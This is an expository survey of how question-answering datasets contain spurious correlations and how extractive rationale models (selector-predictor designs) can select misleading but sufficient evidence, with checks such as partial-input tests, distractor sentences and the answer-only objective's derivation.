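# Spurious correlations in question answering and how extractive rationale models inherit them

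## Extractive rationales in question answering

In question answering, a model answers questions in ordinary language. In the form called reading comprehension, it also receives a passage containing the information it needs. Developers train the model on thousands of questions that people have already answered, adjusting it until its answers match theirs. This training does not separate the features of a passage that make an answer correct from those that merely appear alongside correct answers. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and the answer that holds in the dataset but does not make the answer correct. A *shortcut* is a way of answering that relies on such a link. A model that uses a shortcut can still score well on tests, because test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions and the link holds in both.

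An *extractive rationale* is the part of the input text, here usually a set of sentences, that a model selects as evidence for its answer. Because these sentences come directly from the passage, unlike an explanation the model writes itself, a reader can check the answer against two or three sentences instead of a whole article. But if the model relies on a shortcut, it may select the sentence that contains the shortcut, which correlates with the answer but does not support it.

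A constructed example shows the problem at its smallest. The question is "Did the ferry company stop its winter service because of ice?", and the passage has three sentences:

- S1: "The company ended its winter service in 1962."
- S2: "Ice had holed two of its boats, and the insurer would no longer cover them."
- S3: "The closure was officially confirmed in a letter to the port."

The answer is yes, based on S1, which establishes that the service stopped, and S2, which mentions the ice. The passage doesn't explicitly state that the ice stopped the service, but a reader can easily infer it. S3 confirms the closure without giving its cause. However, if the word "officially" mostly accompanies the answer "yes" in the training data, a model can select S3 alone, answer yes, and get full marks, even though S3 would fit a closure caused by a strike or a bankruptcy equally well.

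### Task formats

Most experiments on this problem use one of five task formats. One is the answer-span task, in which the model copies a stretch of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions of this kind on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

A *multi-hop question* requires combining facts from two or more sentences or documents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of them multi-hop and most with a span of text as the answer. In one, the answer is the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died just before that group's debut album came out. One article identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another connects him with Malfunkshun. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences they had relied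 on, which makes the dataset useful for judging rationales.

The usual multiple-choice dataset is MultiRC, which Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Looking Beyond the Surface*. It has about 6,000 questions on 871 paragraphs, and any number of the options may be correct. Its builders wanted questions that no single sentence could answer, so they showed workers each question with one of its evidence sentences at a time and dropped the question if a majority thought any one sentence was enough.

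Yes/no questions, the format of the ferry example, come mainly from *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019). Its 16,000 questions come from Google searches by people who did not know the answer and had no passage in front of them. In the training set, 62 per cent of the answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would be 62 per cent accurate on it.

Claim checking uses a statement in place of the question. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators label 185,445 claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information there. For supported and refuted claims, the annotators also recorded the sentences behind the verdict. Their guideline was to ask whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim true, or stronger reason to believe it false. S3 alone would not meet this guideline.

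### The selector and the predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design that most later extractors follow. They split the model into two networks. The *selector* reads the whole text and chooses which parts to keep, and the *predictor* receives only the kept parts and makes the prediction. (Lei and colleagues called them generator and encoder; the clearer names are those of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).)

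During training the selector gives every word a probability of staying in. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask z, a string of ones and zeros in which zₜ = 1 means that word t stays. The predictor f makes its prediction from the kept words, and the training procedure computes a cost:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖f(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here x is the text and y the correct output, so the squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term penalises every kept word. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Because each word is either kept or dropped, the loss has no ordinary gradient with respect to the selection. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks for each text and shift the selector's probabilities towards those with lower loss. This is an *answer-only objective*, which rewards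 a selection only for letting the predictor give the correct answer, with a penalty on length. No term measures whether the selection is evidence for the answer, and the length penalty favours S3, a single sentence, over S1 and S2 together.

Lei and colleagues found spurious correlation in their own data. They predicted beer drinkers' ratings of appearance, smell and palate from written reviews, and the ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, since people who like one thing about a beer tend to like the rest. They thought this could interfere with training on all of the roughly 1.5 million reviews, so for each aspect they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with a weaker correlation. They trained on those subsets and tested on about 1,000 separate reviews, in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence covers. In the test reviews, 80 to 96 per cent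 of the words their best selector kept came from sentences about the right aspect. This is a strong result, but they had already removed part of the spurious correlation from the training data.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) adapted rationale extraction to question answering in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*. Their selector keeps or drops whole sentences, and where the task has a question, the predictor always receives it in full. The error term becomes −log q(y | z), which grows as the predictor's probability for the correct answer y shrinks. They set a target share of the text to select, for example 10 per cent if annotators mark about that much, and penalise selection probabilities that deviate from it, rather than penalising each selected sentence. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) dropped joint training in *Learning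 to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their system, FRESH, trains an ordinary model on the full text, uses that model's importance scores to pick out snippets, and then trains a separate predictor on the snippets alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) still introduce rationale extraction through this two-step design.

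None of these methods needs marked evidence, but a selector can also be trained on *human rationales*, the sentences or words that annotators marked as the evidence for an answer. Paranjape and colleagues replace the length penalty with a term that falls as the selector gives the marked sentences higher probability. In the ferry example, such a term directly rewards selecting S1 and S2, regardless of which answer the word "officially" predicts. Marking evidence is expensive, however, because somebody has to read every passage, and BoolQ's passages come from entire encyclopedia articles.

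Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for such a model. A person affected by a decision can dispute it by pointing to words that the model wrongly ignored or by arguing that the selected words do not support the outcome. A developer can find the source of an error. If the ferry model selects S3, the fault lies in the selection, and if it selects S1 and S2 and still answers no, the fault lies in the predictor. A user who does not know the right answer can look at the selected text to decide how far to trust the model. Jain and colleagues add that without knowing what a model used, nobody can tell whether it used sensitive features such as gender. All of these uses fail if the selected text is not what the reader takes it to be.

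### Sufficient, faithful, plausible

A rationale is *sufficient* for a model if the model can predict the answer from the rationale alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures this by taking the model's probability for its predicted answer given the whole text and subtracting its probability for the same answer given only the rationale. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 from the whole ferry passage and 0.88 from S3, the difference is 0.02, so S3 is sufficient for that model, although no person could answer from it. A companion measure, *comprehensiveness*, is how far the probability drops when the rationale is deleted from the text.

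Sufficiency-type scores deserve some caution even for their intended purpose. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether low values of one such score, which should indicate informative rationales, correlate with correct predictions. The correlation tended to be in the opposite direction for the language models BERT and GPT-Neo, and there was none for ModernBERT.

A rationale is *faithful* if the predictor really used it. The selector and predictor design largely ensures this, because the predictor never sees sentences outside the selection. Other designs do not. In *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020), one model reads everything, writes its answer, and then lists the numbers of the supporting sentences. Such a model could answer yes because of "officially" and still list S1 and S2, having learned from annotators what evidence usually looks like. The listed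 sentences would support the answer even though the model had not relied on them. This is hard to detect from outside the model. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model, and validating them remains an open problem.

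A rationale is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing. S1 and S2 are plausible regardless of which model selected them or why. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached. A convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its prediction may leave the judge worse off than an odd-looking explanation would. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people can only say whether an explanation looks right to them.

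The shortcut model selects S3 and passes it to the predictor, which answers yes with high confidence, so the rationale is sufficient. It is also faithful, in the sense used in the literature on this design, because the predictor received no other sentence. This kind of faithfulness establishes which sentences the predictor received, but not what it used in them. The rationale can therefore be faithful and still mislead, as it does here. A reader assumes that a selected sentence supports the answer through its meaning, and will probably take the letter to the port as official confirmation that ice closed the service, when the predictor used only one adverb.

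In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg went further and asked whether the words need to matter at all. They trained a separate classifier to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, meaning the positions of the kept words without the words themselves. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, and 41 per cent of the time on news topics, where chance is 25 per cent. The pattern of kept words therefore carries information about the answer, and nothing in the design stops the predictor from using it, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor does so.

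### ERASER and rationale F1

ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, puts seven datasets with human rationales into one format and provides common measures. It includes altered versions of BoolQ, MultiRC and FEVER. Its BoolQ documents average about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 108 for the original passages. ERASER also turns each MultiRC answer option into a separate true-or-false item and removes the FEVER claims that lack enough information to judge.

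The usual measure of agreement with annotators is *rationale F1*. Precision is the share of the selected text that annotators also marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the model selected, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Lakhotia and colleagues count in whole sentences. For the ferry passage, where the human rationale is S1 and S2, the possible selections include these:

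| Selected | Precision | Recall | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| S2, S3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| S1, S2, S3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting the entire passage scores 0.80, better than selecting S2 alone, so an F1 score means little without the length of the selection. The score also depends on the unit counted. DeYoung and colleagues count tokens, and counting words instead of sentences raises the score for S2 with S3 from 0.50 to 0.61, because S2 is the longest sentence. They also report IOU F1, which counts a selected span as a match when its overlap with a marked span is more than half the length of their union.

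Rationale F1 measures plausibility or something close to it, but the human annotations it relies on are inconsistent and incomplete. When DeYoung and colleagues had several people mark the same documents, the annotators' token F1 against one another was 0.87 on FEVER, 0.75 on MultiRC and 0.62 on BoolQ. Thorne and colleagues gave a sample of FEVER claims to experts with no suggested time limit, and found that the ordinary annotators had marked 72 per cent of the evidence the experts selected. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences. A model therefore loses points when it selects a good sentence that the annotators didn't mark.

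Even so, the differences between training regimes are too large to attribute to the annotators. With an answer-only objective, Paranjape and colleagues' extractor reached a token F1 of 24.9 out of 100 on MultiRC, below the 29.1 for counting the whole passage as the rationale. With human rationales for a quarter of the training examples, it reached 54.0, and its score for correct answers rose from 62.1 to 66.4, close to the 66.8 of a model that reads the whole passage. On FEVER, token F1 rose from 42.7 to 63.9. These figures may slightly overstate how well the answer-only runs perform, since Paranjape and colleagues chose the settings for those runs by agreement with human rationales on the development data.

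DeYoung and colleagues also trained Lei and colleagues' design with and without human rationales. Removing the rationales barely changed the answer scores but reduced token F1 to zero on both MultiRC and FEVER, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the failure. On MultiRC, the answer score fell from 0.655 to 0.648 and token F1 from 0.456 to 0.000, which they attribute to unstable training. On FEVER, the answer score fell from 0.719 to 0.718 and token F1 from 0.234 to zero.

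## Checking a question-answering dataset for shortcuts

A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, so a developer can check the dataset for such correlations before training an extractor. The easiest checks measure how many questions a shortcut could answer. Testing whether a trained model uses the shortcut takes more work, because it usually requires altering the passages. Most of the scores below come from models published between 2017 and 2021. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are better evidence about the datasets than about how a 2026 model would behave on them.

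### Removing the question or the passage

The answer to a reading comprehension question should depend on both the question and the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the question or the passage from the examples in five datasets. To remove the question, they assigned a random question to each passage and its answer. To remove the passage, they randomised it, and where the model has to select its answer from the text, they scattered the candidate answers among random words. They left the design of each model unchanged.

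In three of the datasets, the model fills a gap in a text. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences of a story and supplies the word missing from the 21st. In Who-did-What, it supplies a person's name removed from a news sentence, using another article about the same events. In CNN, it supplies a name removed from a summary of a news article, with all names replaced by codes so that it can't use what it has learned about particular people. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores for overlap with the correct answer.

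| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the story. Its answers may still be reasonable, since an English sentence often allows only one preposition. But if the story adds nothing, the sentences an extractor selects from it are unlikely to be the reason for the answer. The fifth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 artificial tasks generated from templates, and results varied widely between tasks. On one task, the model scored 91 per cent with only the question and 93 per cent with the full input. On four others, it scored more than 80 per cent with only the passage.

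Models given only the question or only the passage score low on SQuAD, and Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset unusually carefully designed. However, a low score only rules out shortcuts that work from one input. SQuAD models often match the question's words against the passage, which requires both. The result also depends on the model tested, because a stronger one might find a cue that this one missed.

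For yes/no questions, the baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is 62 per cent in BoolQ. In the ferry example, removing the question would expose the shortcut, because the model would still answer yes based on the word "officially" in the passage.

Multiple-choice questions have a third input, the options, which can give the answer away. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model on only the questions and options of WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset built from Wikipedia. It scored 59.7 per cent, while three published systems that read the documents scored 56.0, 62.8 and 64.8. In one question about a person's employer, only one option was an organisation that could have employed anyone. Chen and Durrett then made HotpotQA multiple-choice by adding nine random entities to each correct answer. A model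 trained on only the questions and options scored 68.0 per cent, and the better of two models also trained on the passages scored 70.0. Random wrong options are easier to dismiss than well-chosen ones, but adding more of them did not change the pattern.

*Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* (2020) describes the reverse experiment, which removes the question and keeps the passage and options. The language model BERT lost very little accuracy, whether the question was missing from both training and testing or only from testing. The first result shows that a model can learn to do almost as well on this data without the question, but the second reveals more about the model itself, because BERT had the question during training and still learned to rely on it very little.

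The paper's explanation is that BERT matched words in the options with words in the passage. One of its tests, which replaced a wrong option with a random sentence from the passage, supports this. The change made BERT less accurate than random guessing on two datasets. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four options per question, its accuracy fell from 68.9 to 20.2 per cent. On DREAM, which has dialogues and three options per question, it fell from 61.5 to 20.9 per cent.

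### Trying simple rules

Partial-input scores show that a cue exists without identifying it. The next step is to write the likely cues as rules and count the questions each rule answers correctly. These are the usual candidates:

| Shortcut | Rule to run |
|---|---|
| Answer type | Choose the only phrase of the kind the question word asks for, such as a date for "when" |
| Word overlap | Choose the sentence that shares the most content words with the question |
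| Position | Choose an answer from a fixed place, such as the first sentence |
| Option overlap | Choose the option that shares the most words with the passage |
| Word and label | Choose the answer that usually accompanies a certain word, as "yes" accompanies "officially" |

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, give an example of the answer-type rule. A question asks when a magazine began, and the passage refers to the magazine in three different ways. A careful reader has to work out that all three refer to the same publication, but a model can skip that step because the passage contains only one date. For word overlap, they treat a question as solvable by matching if more than 75 per cent of its content words appear in the answer sentence, and as unsolvable by matching if fewer than 25 per cent do.

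Shortening the questions can test the answer-type rule. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) cut HotpotQA questions to the first five tokens, starting from the question word. Most of the shortened questions seemed to lack critical information, yet their model's F1 fell only from 67.1 to 52.1. To test for position shortcuts, Kaushik and Lipton gave a model only the last of the 20 story sentences in the Children's Book Test. Its accuracy on missing names was 22.8 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent with the whole story, but its accuracy on common nouns fell from 31.6 to 24.8 per cent.

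A rule can answer many questions correctly without being spurious. For example, the sentence that shares the most words with a question often does answer it, so a sensible reader would look there first. If a model does much worse on questions where the rule gives the wrong answer than on the rest, it may be following the rule, although those questions may also be harder for other reasons. This check can only find cues that somebody has thought to write down as rules.

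### Checking whether a multi-hop question needs several facts

In its usual format, HotpotQA provides ten paragraphs per question, two that the question writer used and eight that a search program picked for similar wording. Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It read each one separately with the question, produced an answer and a "no answer here" score, and took the answer from the paragraph where that score was lowest. It reached an F1 of 67.1, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8 with the same ten paragraphs.

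One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. A reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without using the reserve. People can take such shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 questions with all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs.

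Min and colleagues then sorted 100 questions of the bridge type, in which an entity links the two paragraphs, as the bonobo does. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak competition from other paragraphs, mostly because none offered an answer of the right type. Another 26 contained more conditions than they needed. For example, one describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, though the company had only one founder. Eight were simple one-step questions, and the last four had wrong or ambiguous answers. In the 26 questions with redundant conditions, one paragraph does establish the answer, so a question that needs only one paragraph does not necessarily contain a shortcut.

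Using harder distractor paragraphs only partly solved the problem. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight original distractors with paragraphs that their model rated as likely to contain the answer, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on distractors chosen the same way, the model recovered to 60.1, still without combining information from different paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett ran a similar test on single sentences, which is closer to what a rationale extractor does. Their model scored each sentence separately and had to choose one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions and 66.1 per cent of WikiHop questions, compared with 5.4 and 6.5 per cent for random choice. One question is about where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, mentions a hotel company and its head office, so word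 overlap is enough to find it. These figures may overstate the problem a little, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

A model can also find both necessary facts without connecting them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this disconnected reasoning. In the paper's example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A model could pick the only sentence about the start of the Cold War, separately pick the only one about a country gaining independence, and answer "India" without comparing the years.

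The test for disconnected reasoning splits the set of supporting facts F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂. The model answers once with F₂ removed from the context and once with F₁ removed, and the test keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is correct, the model did not need to connect the two parts. With n supporting facts there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, and success on any of them counts as disconnected reasoning. For each question, the disconnected score is the lower of the model's score on this test and its score on the original question.

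On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the disconnected score. A much simpler network had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning. To check the method, Trivedi and colleagues tested a model that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect information from different paragraphs. As expected, its disconnected score was almost the same as its full score.

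When XLNet was trained on the split contexts to identify the supporting evidence, it reached an F1 of 91.2 on supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences, even though no single input contained all the evidence. A high rationale F1 on HotpotQA is therefore weak evidence that a model has connected the sentences it selected.

A model that learned the missing fact in training can connect it with the others and still be counted by the test as disconnected. This weakness probably matters more for today's large models. Trivedi and colleagues instead require the model to detect when a supporting fact is missing, and they give no credit for a question unless the model judges every version of it correctly. On data altered in this way, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

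### Adding misleading text to the passage

The remaining check keeps the question and answer and adds text that would mislead a model using a shortcut. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for SQuAD by adding a *distractor sentence*, which resembles evidence but does not support the correct answer. Their method, AddSent, has four steps:

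1. Change the question's meaning by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
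4. Have five crowd workers correct the grammar and three others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. Across 16 published models and 1,000 questions, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6 per cent of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence.

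Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop comes from taking the worst result over several attempts, which also counts ordinary mistakes. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while the models still lost between 20 and 34 points. Models were more robust when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage word for word. This fits the explanation that they were comparing wording, since the sentence with the correct answer was then the closer match.

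*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) added whole documents to HotpotQA examples. Jiang and Bansal first read 50 bridge questions and found that 26 had a shortcut to the answer. Their method copies the document containing the answer, replaces the answer with a similar word, and replaces the title, which is usually the entity linking the two original documents. The copy then contains a false answer to the last part of the question but has no connection to the first part.

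*Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Dua, dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this test. A question asks when the university represented by a certain basketball team was founded. One document links the team to Virginia Commonwealth University, and another says the university was founded in 1838. The added document describes a "Dartmouth University", also in Richmond, Virginia, founded in 1938. The model changed its answer to 1938, although nothing connects the team to Dartmouth. The paper's own question-generating selector holds up better on this test.

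Jiang and Bansal also add a genuine document with the borrowed title, because a model might otherwise learn to ignore any document with an out-of-place title. They remove irrelevant documents to keep the total at ten. In one version, with four altered copies of each answer document, their baseline's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3 to 26.7 per cent. For the same model also trained to mark the supporting sentences, the share fell from 43.1 to 34.0 per cent. They checked 50 altered examples by hand and found none in which the added documents contradicted the correct answer.

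A large drop on such a test is good evidence that a model depends on the cue that the added text imitates. A small drop is harder to interpret, particularly if the model was trained on similar examples. Jia and Liang retrained one model with their distractors and raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the same model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the familiar fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies both the position and the fake answers in its training data. A developer who trains on distractors should also test on distractors built differently.

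### Which shortcuts models learn first

A dataset usually contains several competing cues, and models learn some more readily than others. Lai and colleagues studied this with pairs of questions made from SQuAD. In each pair, one version had a shortcut and the other required the model to recognise a paraphrase. For the answer-type shortcut, they reworded the question by machine translation through German and Chinese and back to English, then made the shortcut version by deleting the sentences with competing answers of the same type. A second set tested word overlap in a similar way. The two versions of a question were otherwise nearly the same, so it is unlikely that one group is harder for some other reason.

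BiDAF, a reading comprehension network, scored 69 F1 on the harder answer-type questions when trained only on such questions, but 55 when 90 per cent of its training questions had the shortcut. BERT, trained separately on each version, reached 90 F1 on its training data after 250 steps with the shortcut and 350 without. Lai and colleagues also masked part of BERT's last layer to imitate a smaller model. It needed 96 units to reach 91 F1 on the shortcut questions and 384 units to reach the same score on the others.

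They suggest that training favours the shortcut because it is the easiest way to reduce the total error early on. If most questions have a shortcut, the few left unsolved do little to make the model learn anything harder. The training curves are consistent with this. When 90 per cent of the training questions had shortcuts, BiDAF's gap between questions with and without them opened early and stayed wide. At 10 per cent, the gap peaked at 0.27 and then narrowed, though only to 0.24.

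*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examines which shortcuts models learn when several would work on the same training set. Answer-span models more readily learn to use the answer's position, and multiple-choice models more readily learn to use words that accompany the correct label. Models that learn these preferred shortcuts tend to lie in flatter and deeper regions of the loss surface, where error is low and changes little when the parameters shift slightly. The paper proposes that this causes the preference.

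For someone repairing a dataset, the paper's more useful result is that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples needed to discourage it. Counterexamples are training questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The position shortcut should therefore take fairly few counterexamples to discourage. In answer-span tasks, changing the share of counterexamples was not enough by itself to discourage the word-overlap and answer-type shortcuts.

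### Confirming that a model uses the cue

High accuracy on partial input does not prove that a model uses the shortcut, because a model trained without the question has to rely on whatever is left, while one that has the question may not. Removal tests and simple rules therefore show only what a model could do. They still matter, because if a shortcut answers most of the test questions, a high test score is no longer evidence of reading. To show what a particular model does, someone has to train it normally and then change its input, as Trivedi and colleagues did with XLNet.

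*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the intervention. Its main experiments use natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A large language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system removes duplicates, repairs faulty code, and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

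An odds ratio can measure the association between a word and an answer. Suppose the answer is yes for 90 per cent of passages containing "officially" and 62 per cent of the others. The odds of a yes would be 9 to 1 with the word and about 1.6 to 1 without it, so the odds ratio would be about 5.5.

The next stage tests whether the trained model uses the pattern. It first checks whether the model predicts the associated label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. If it does, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the trained model's probability for the associated label falls reliably after the rewrite, the pattern counts as confirmed. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

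Of ten cues found in the inference data, this procedure confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining. One cue had an odds ratio of about 10, but neither model used it. Two models trained on the same data can therefore differ in which correlations they use, and a strong correlation may go unused. On film reviews and similar sentiment data, the procedure tested 13 cues and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words of praise are what the task measures. The classifier may still use such words, because an edit that preserves the sentiment has to leave or add other signs of it.

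They tested the full procedure on classifiers for inference, toxicity and sentiment. It should carry over fairly directly to yes/no questions and claim checking, which also have a fixed set of labels, but answer-span tasks would need a different definition of the associated answer. The procedure can only find cues that fit in a short true-or-false expression, which excludes topic and style. An edit may also change more than the intended cue. For the ferry model, the edit would turn S3 into "The closure was confirmed in a letter to the port." If the probability of "yes" dropped sharply across many passages edited this way, the developer would have good evidence that the model relies on "officially".

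## How training for correct answers selects misleading evidence

A spurious correlation in a dataset harms a reader only when an extractor presents it as evidence. A training objective that scores only the answer can reward the extractor for doing this, even when the passage contains proper evidence.

### Deriving the answer-only objective

Let q be the question, x the passage, z a selection of sentences from it and y the correct answer. The selector gives each possible selection a probability p(z | x, q). The predictor reads the question and the selected sentences and gives the correct answer a probability p(y | z, q). Nobody has marked the right selection, so the model's overall probability for the correct answer is an average over all of them:

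p(y | x, q) = Σ_z p(z | x, q) p(y | z, q)

Training adjusts both networks to raise the logarithm of this sum across the training examples (all logarithms here are natural). A passage of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, which is 8 for the three-sentence ferry passage but more than 33 million for a 25-sentence passage, so computing the sum directly is impractical for long passages.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, set out the usual way around this. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so:

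log Σ_z p(z | x, q) p(y | z, q) ≥ Σ_z p(z | x, q) log p(y | z, q)

Training raises the right-hand side, which it can estimate from a few randomly drawn selections. Lei and colleagues' loss has the same form, but uses squared error instead of the logarithm because they were predicting ratings. The two sides differ when the selector divides its probability among selections that score differently. If it splits its probability equally between a selection that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1, the left side is −0.69 and the right side is −1.20. Since the right-hand side is an average, it is highest when the selector puts all its probability on the best-scoring selection.

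So far, nothing stops the selector from keeping the whole passage. A length penalty of λ per sentence prevents this, and the score of a selection becomes:

score(z) = log p(y | z, q) − λ × (number of sentences in z)

For the ferry question, suppose that the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 from S3 and 0.88 from S1 and S2 together, and that λ is 0.05. These numbers are invented, but S3 could plausibly give the higher probability because it contains the word "officially".

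| Selection | log p(yes) | Length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | −0.105 | 0.05 | −0.155 |
| S1, S2 | −0.128 | 0.10 | −0.228 |

Both selections give the right answer, but the misleading one, S3, scores higher. It would score higher without the penalty too, though by a smaller margin. With the penalty, S1 and S2 together would have to give "yes" a probability above 0.946 to outscore S3, and all three sentences together would need about 0.995. S3 never mentions ice, but this doesn't affect its score. It would if the objective also included question likelihood, the probability that a language model assigns to the question given the selected text.

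### Causes and companions of the answer

Over a whole dataset, the answer-only objective measures information. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, split the average of −log p(y | z) into two parts. One is the entropy H(y | z), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the selection is known. The other is the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, which ideal training reduces to zero. With the question included, the best achievable loss is therefore H(y | z, q). The dataset fixes H(y | q), so minimising this loss over selections is the same as maximising the mutual information:

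I(y; z | q) = H(y | q) − H(y | z, q)

Researchers call this the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI. Mutual information is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the selected text determines the answer, the answer influences the text, or both depend on something else.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, give an example in which a model predicts from a beer review whether the rating for smell is good. The comments on smell cause the rating, in the sense that it depends on what they describe. The reviewer's overall verdict partly reflects the smell rating, and the comments on palate have no direct link to it. Chang and colleagues set the probabilities so that each of the three indicates the rating correctly 90 per cent of the time, and MMI therefore does not favour the comments on smell. If the overall verdict matched the rating 95 per cent of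 the time instead, MMI would select the verdict.

In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue that in real data the cause usually predicts the answer at least as well as the features that accompany it, because the cause is present in every example and an accompanying feature is sometimes missing. In their example, a good brand tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good. If each link in the chain holds 90 per cent of the time, comments on appearance predict the appearance rating with 90 per cent accuracy, and comments on taste predict it with 75.6 per cent accuracy. An ideally trained extractor with no length penalty would therefore choose the comments on appearance.

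In practice, however, training moves in small steps and may settle before it finds the best selection. Liu and colleagues describe the pull from one selection to another as the fall in loss divided by how far the selector's parameters have to move. In their example, a selector that starts on irrelevant words has a loss of 0.69. Moving to the comments on taste lowers the loss by 0.14, and moving to those on appearance lowers it by 0.37. The pull towards taste is still stronger if the parameters have to move more than about 2.7 times as far to reach the comments on appearance.

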